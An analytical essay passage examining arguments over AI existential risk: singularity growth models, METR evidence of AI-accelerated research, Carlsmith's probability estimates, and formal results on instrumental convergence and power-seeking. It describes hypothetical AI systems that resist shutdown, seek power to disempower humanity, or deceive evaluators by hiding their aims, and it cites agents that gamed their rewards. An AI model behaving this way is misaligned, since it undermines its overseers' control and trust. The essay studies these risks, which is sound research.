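The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one in a 2025 draft, *Rebooting the Singularity*. The weak hypothesis predicts a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong one adds the growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and survives most of the objections.

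Several of Thorstad's reasons are less convincing against the weak version. Physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas will eventually slow any growth, but this may happen only after a burst that governments and safety researchers cannot keep up with. According to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also expect limits on software to bound the explosion, and put the chance of a burst worth more than ten years of progress at 20%. Such a burst would fall far short of Bostrom's vertical line but would still be extremely disruptive. However, people who predict catastrophe from the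 weak version can no longer simply assume a system with overwhelming power.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a growth model in which research drives progress but each advance makes the next one harder. In a simple model of this kind, A is the level of AI software, R is research effort, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to R/A<sup>β</sup>. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Once AI does the research, better software also increases research effort. If R is proportional to A<sup>γ</sup>, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>γ−β</sup>, and progress accelerates whenever γ is greater than β.

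Kirk-Giannini and Davidson set γ to 1 by default, so doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if r, which equals 1/β here, is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort eventually more than doubles the quality of the software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a condition of the same form, in which an explosion occurs if and only if returns exceed 1.

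Thorstad's chip figures show how ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. That makes β about 0.2 and r about 5. If research effort had grown as fast as chip capacity, it would have outweighed the fall in productivity more than 100,000 times over. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the amount of software doing research might. Thorstad's best statistic on diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, although the calculation does not account for physical limits and, because it concerns chips, cannot show that AI software meets the condition.

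Estimates of r for software don't clearly favour either side. For programs that solve linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimisation, the draft gives 1.51. A reader pointed out that the study it cites also has a median of 1.077. Kirk-Giannini said he preferred the study's simpler estimates because he was a little suspicious of its more complex model. After a correction, one of the draft's 90% intervals runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values at which progress would slow down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, but accepts that returns could plausibly be high enough to avoid such a slowdown.

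### Whether copies count as researchers

The same reader doubted that γ is 1, because two copies of an AI are identical, while two people bring different training and ideas to a problem. Running five copies of ChatGPT does not make the resulting research idea five times as good, and a company staffed by thousands of copies of one engineer would have all of that engineer's blind spots. The reader also cited OpenAI results in which accuracy rose linearly as computing power rose exponentially.

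Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He imagined copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies would begin with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hires more people must draw on a limited pool of talent, so each new recruit tends to be worse than the last. The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava might contribute as much as separate researchers, but expected each additional copy to contribute less.

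How much this matters depends on r, because progress accelerates if γ × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.51, γ only has to exceed about 0.66, so copies could fall well short of human teams without stopping the explosion. If r is 1.077, γ has to exceed 0.93, and a modest amount of groupthink would stop the explosion.

Copies also need computers for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where the supply of computing power is fixed. If extra researchers can easily substitute for experiments, returns as high as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson suppose are enough for an explosion. If they cannot, adding researchers soon stops helping, and an explosion requires each discovery to make later ones easier, which is the opposite of what Thorstad's fishing data suggest. His bottleneck argument is therefore strongest when he combines it with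 the argument about ideas, and the issue depends on how much AI researchers can learn without large experiments.

### An exponential measure of ability

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had done so. A candidate appeared in March 2025, a year after the journal accepted his paper. The AI evaluator METR measures how long tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert two hours, which the AI may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

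The horizon has grown exponentially. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 197 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year and would grow a thousandfold in about three and a half years. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the horizons differ in length.

This trend weakens Thorstad's claim that no plausible measure exists, but it does not establish that intelligence grows exponentially, because a task that takes ten times as long may not need ten times the intelligence. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of the result than when automatic tests score it. The trend does not refute the point about computing power either, because computing power also grew exponentially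 over these years.

The earlier data on the shape of the curve favour Thorstad. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. But AI contributed little to AI research for most of that period, so hyperbolic growth would have had little chance to appear. The faster doubling since 2023 may have another cause. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, accounted for a sizeable share of computing spending. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so the time horizon can no longer settle the question.

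### Evidence from inside Anthropic

More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

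The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

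Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

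The assessment bears on three of Thorstad's premises. He wrote in 2024 that Bostrom had no evidence that AI would turn its reasoning to improving AI, and METR has now found signs that it is doing so at a leading company. Ideas may still be getting harder to find, but research effort at Anthropic has so far grown faster than the difficulty. Bottlenecks have not yet stopped the acceleration. These findings make the weak hypothesis considerably more credible than when Thorstad published.

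This evidence gives much less support to the strong claim, which requires a rate of progress that keeps rising, not just a jump to a higher rate. Bostrom's equation shows how the two could look alike at first. At the start of his model, the system contributes as much effort as its human researchers, so its intelligence grows twice as fast as it would with people alone. By the time its intelligence has doubled, it is growing three times as fast. A single improvement in research tools could also double the rate of progress without raising it further. METR's estimate covers about one year and fits both patterns. If the rate at Anthropic kept climbing through 2027, a one-time gain would become a poor explanation. But a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes about ten doublings, and ideas, experiments or chips could run short during any of them.

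## What supports the estimates of catastrophe from AI

Fast progress in AI would not by itself be a catastrophe. Anyone who puts a number on the danger also needs reasons to think that capable systems would turn against people and win. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out such reasons in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

### Six premises and a product

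Carlsmith divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. A system is aligned if it has the goals its designers intend, and misaligned otherwise. Thorstad's figures come from his review of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, where he gave the kind of probabilities he leaves out of his papers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
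|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% | 0.5% |
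| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.00002%** |

*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, says that Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% about a year later. Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises seem more likely to be true. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives an estimate of 9.9%.

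Thorstad thinks Carlsmith barely argues for the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. In a 2023 post in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad wrote that more power would also help toddlers and toads achieve their goals, but nobody infers that they would try to take over the world. Carlsmith needed to show that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower everyone, and Thorstad complained that "we have literally not seen an argument for this claim."

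Lowering Carlsmith's estimate for the disempowerment step from 40% to 1% cuts his total to about 0.13%, or one in 780, which is still thousands of times higher than Thorstad's total of about one in 4.5 million. Most of the remaining gap comes from the alignment premise. Using Thorstad's 0.1% for that premise divides Carlsmith's total by 400, while using his 0.5% for disempowerment divides it by 80. Thorstad's low total therefore depends even more on alignment being easy than on disempowerment being unlikely.

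Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews. Of the eleven reviewers who gave disempowerment its own probability, seven put it at 50% or more, so Carlsmith's 40% was not especially alarmist. Their overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's to above 77%, with a median of about 3%. The highest was more than a million times the lowest, although the reviewers had all read the same report. The questionnaire they received, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, presents the report's figures as rough probabilities. Nobody can check these probabilities against past cases, so they express each person's judgement of the arguments.

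### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Other critics think the method understates the danger. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. One worry is that people given a long list of premises tend to assign each a moderate probability, which guarantees a small product. They may also forget that the later premises are more likely if the early ones hold.

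The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing of the question lowers the resulting risk estimate. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while Lifland would rather ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state required five successes, each with an 80% chance given the others, the chance of reaching it would be only 33%.

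The reviews contain signs of both problems. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Lifland's multiply to 30%, and he raised this to between 35% and 40% to include all kinds of existential catastrophe involving AI, because Carlsmith's premises cover only one route to such a catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is still correct if each one is estimated assuming the previous premises are true. It also shows readers where people disagree, which a single overall guess would hide. A badly argued premise may still be fairly likely, so Thorstad's criticism of the disempowerment premise does not by itself justify an estimate of 1%, let alone 0.5%.

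### Who has to prove what

Thorstad bases his case for low figures on the burden of proof. In a December 2025 post on Reflective Altruism, he argues that an implausible claim should keep a low probability until someone gives a strong argument for it. His example is a future in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup> without anyone having to refute it first. Countless detailed stories about the future compete, and since they cannot all be true, most must be very unlikely.

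This is right about detailed stories, but "AI will disempower humanity" is a broad claim that could come true in many ways. Counting the rival stories is little help in estimating its probability, just as counting the possible wars is little help in predicting whether one will start next year.

People also disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Richard Chappell objects that Thorstad treats his own starting point as the default and demands that others argue for theirs. Chappell also finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, such as his apparent confidence that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years. With AI, a sceptic can start from the fact that no technology has ever overthrown its makers, while a worried person can start from the fact that humans control the fate of other animals largely because they are more intelligent. Neither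 starting point is obviously neutral, so both sides need to defend their own.

Precaution is another reason to question Thorstad's standard. A regulator orders a dam inspection without waiting for proof that the dam will probably burst. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* contrasts conservative decision-makers with conservative predictors, who avoid forecasts that sound extreme. Avoiding such forecasts can lead a society to take more extreme risks.

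But the probability still matters under a precautionary approach. Leaving aside future generations, a 0.13% chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive today means an expected loss of about 10 million lives. At $5,000 per life, removing that risk entirely would be worth roughly $50 billion. At Thorstad's figure, the expected loss is about 1,800 lives, and removing the risk would be worth only $9 million.

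Thorstad asks for an argument as strong as the response it supports. The responses he mentions are the British government's 2023 summit, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and a California bill. His standard is reasonable for expensive measures, but it also implies that a weaker argument can justify cheap ones, such as testing systems before release.

### The climate and biology cases

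*Exaggerating the Risks* began with dangers for which there is more evidence than there is for AI. Thorstad compared Ord's estimate of one in a thousand for climate change with a long report by John Halstead, another effective altruist, and concluded that Ord's estimate was much too high. One reader objected that Thorstad had mostly compared one effective altruist with another and ignored climate researchers outside the movement. Another pointed out that Ord had offered a rough guess, not a study of scenarios.

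Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics much higher, at about one in thirty over the next century. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's reasons, including the worry that cheaper biotechnology will reach more of the rare people who want to kill everyone. He accepts that some of the trends Ord cites are real but finds no detailed account of how they lead to a risk that high.

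Practitioners lend this some support. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and reports that bioweapons are very hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. But Ord's estimate covers a century, and laboratory work that is difficult now may be easy by the 2080s.

Thorstad went further and wrote that experts widely believe the existential risk from biology to be quite low. A reader who generally admires his work replied that his post cited only three sources for this: a group of researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. The reader also complained about Thorstad's use of a forecasting tournament. Thorstad reported that expert forecasters without special knowledge of biology lowered their median estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%,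 but left out that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%.

The specialists' figure is about a third of Ord's, which is hardly deep scepticism. Thorstad has good grounds for saying that Ord did not justify one in thirty, but he has not shown that most experts agree with him. Two inflated estimates do not show that the one for AI is also inflated, but they are a reason to check the argument about AI carefully, as Thorstad does in his academic papers.

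### From useful to catastrophic

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad begins by separating Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first, but Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. He could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

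A prediction of catastrophe needs a third claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things like money and power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Many people want a salary, but few rob banks, and very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling it unappealing even if they could.

Thorstad's opponents reply that his bank robbery example assumes human values. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a machine with strange goals could harm people out of indifference. It might also have none of the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Carlsmith adds that whether agents seek power depends on how easily they can get it. Few people spend their lives trying to become billionaires, but almost anyone would cross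 the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

Carlsmith has also conceded that his treatment of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of the report. Unless an AI could take over very easily and in many ways, he sees no clean argument that it would try, only a list of difficulties. His forecast therefore depends heavily on how powerful AI becomes, and so partly on the disputed case for rapid self-improvement.

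Another argument is that AI's goals will be bad enough to make catastrophe likely. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because alignment looks like a hard technical problem. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is not enough to make AI dangerous. For example, a system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that enough success at it would outweigh disempowerment.

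Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but notes that they involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

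### What Turner and colleagues proved

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics. The theorems Thorstad examines in most detail come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and values later rewards somewhat less. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the different rewards the states might carry.

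They then swap the rewards among the states and count how often one state is more powerful than another. If the first state offers a copy of every option that the second offers, it is more powerful than the second under at least as many swaps as it is less powerful. Under some further conditions, the same holds for actions, so moving towards more options is at least as likely to be the best choice as moving towards fewer.

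Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. If all four outcomes have different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible ways of arranging those rewards, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

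Thorstad's first objection, premise shifting, is that the theorems support the wrong claim. They suggest that an agent would resist being switched off, which matters if it already wants to disempower humanity, but they do not show that it would want to. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be harmless ones such as saving the whales.

His second objection uses a thought experiment in which designers add Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters. If 96 of the 100 possible outcomes are Dreamland states in which the agent counts sheep, and each outcome has a different reward, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 96% of the possible arrangements of rewards. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. Either that is true and designers have a simple way to make AI safe, or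 it is absurd, because an intelligent agent would see that the 96 states are much the same, and counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

A defender could count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. The world outside contains many of these and shutdown contains few, so the original result might still hold. But the defender would then have to make some claim about what the agent values, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

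His third objection, motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way, because his upbringing and his ability to learn what is right made his actual values far more likely. Little therefore follows from the number of rearrangements unless someone shows that training could easily produce the bad ones.

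In a 2024 draft, Thorstad objected that the theorems do not cover the choices that designers will make, and that they assume AI would be wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against it. The second objection treats understanding a reason as the same as caring about it, although he separates the two elsewhere in the draft.

### Gallow and Tarsney

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to test whether agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to want the same means. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds few that qualify. One is keeping options open, but that need not favour getting rid of people, since a world without them has fewer agents to interact with. One reader objected that Gallow's models leave out the behaviour in dispute, such as gathering resources now to do better later. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental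 Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is the most useful reply to Thorstad. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it and will run at least a small risk to get there.

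Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents choose when they face them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out, while the second leaves a one in six chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a one in two chance of that outcome instead of one in three.

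The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything it wants. That would tempt most agents unless they were already doing very well or trying meant giving up a lot. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many competing powers. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

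Tarsney's result weakens Thorstad's first objection, because it shows that agents would have a reason to seek control, not merely to stay switched on. It does not answer the third objection, because Tarsney assumes random goals to represent ignorance about what goals AI will have, and he offers no argument that the goals of real systems will be anything like random. He is also not sure that alignment will be hard.

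### Knowing that something is wrong

Thorstad expects AI systems to have better than random goals mainly because language models already understand a lot about morality. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected a plan to collect keys and ignore the chests.

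GPT-4o's answer is good evidence against the old fear that a powerful machine would take an instruction literally because it could not understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what a model will do, because GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary case, with no task to finish and nothing to gain from the harmful option.

In a 2024 draft, Thorstad cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but he offers no evidence that they care about those judgements. This matters because someone can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Thorstad leaves it to his opponents to argue that a superintelligent system would not care about human moral judgements.

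Thorstad himself points out another weakness of asking a model what it would do. A system with the goal of disempowering humanity would gain nothing by revealing its plans, so a safe system and a deceptive one could both give GPT-4o's answer.

Because an AI system could be deceptive, its good answers to moral questions cannot by themselves support a figure as low as the 0.1% Thorstad gave Carlsmith's third premise. The possibility of deception does not show that any system has catastrophic aims. Better evidence about a system's aims would come from watching what it does when a harmful act would help it finish a task.
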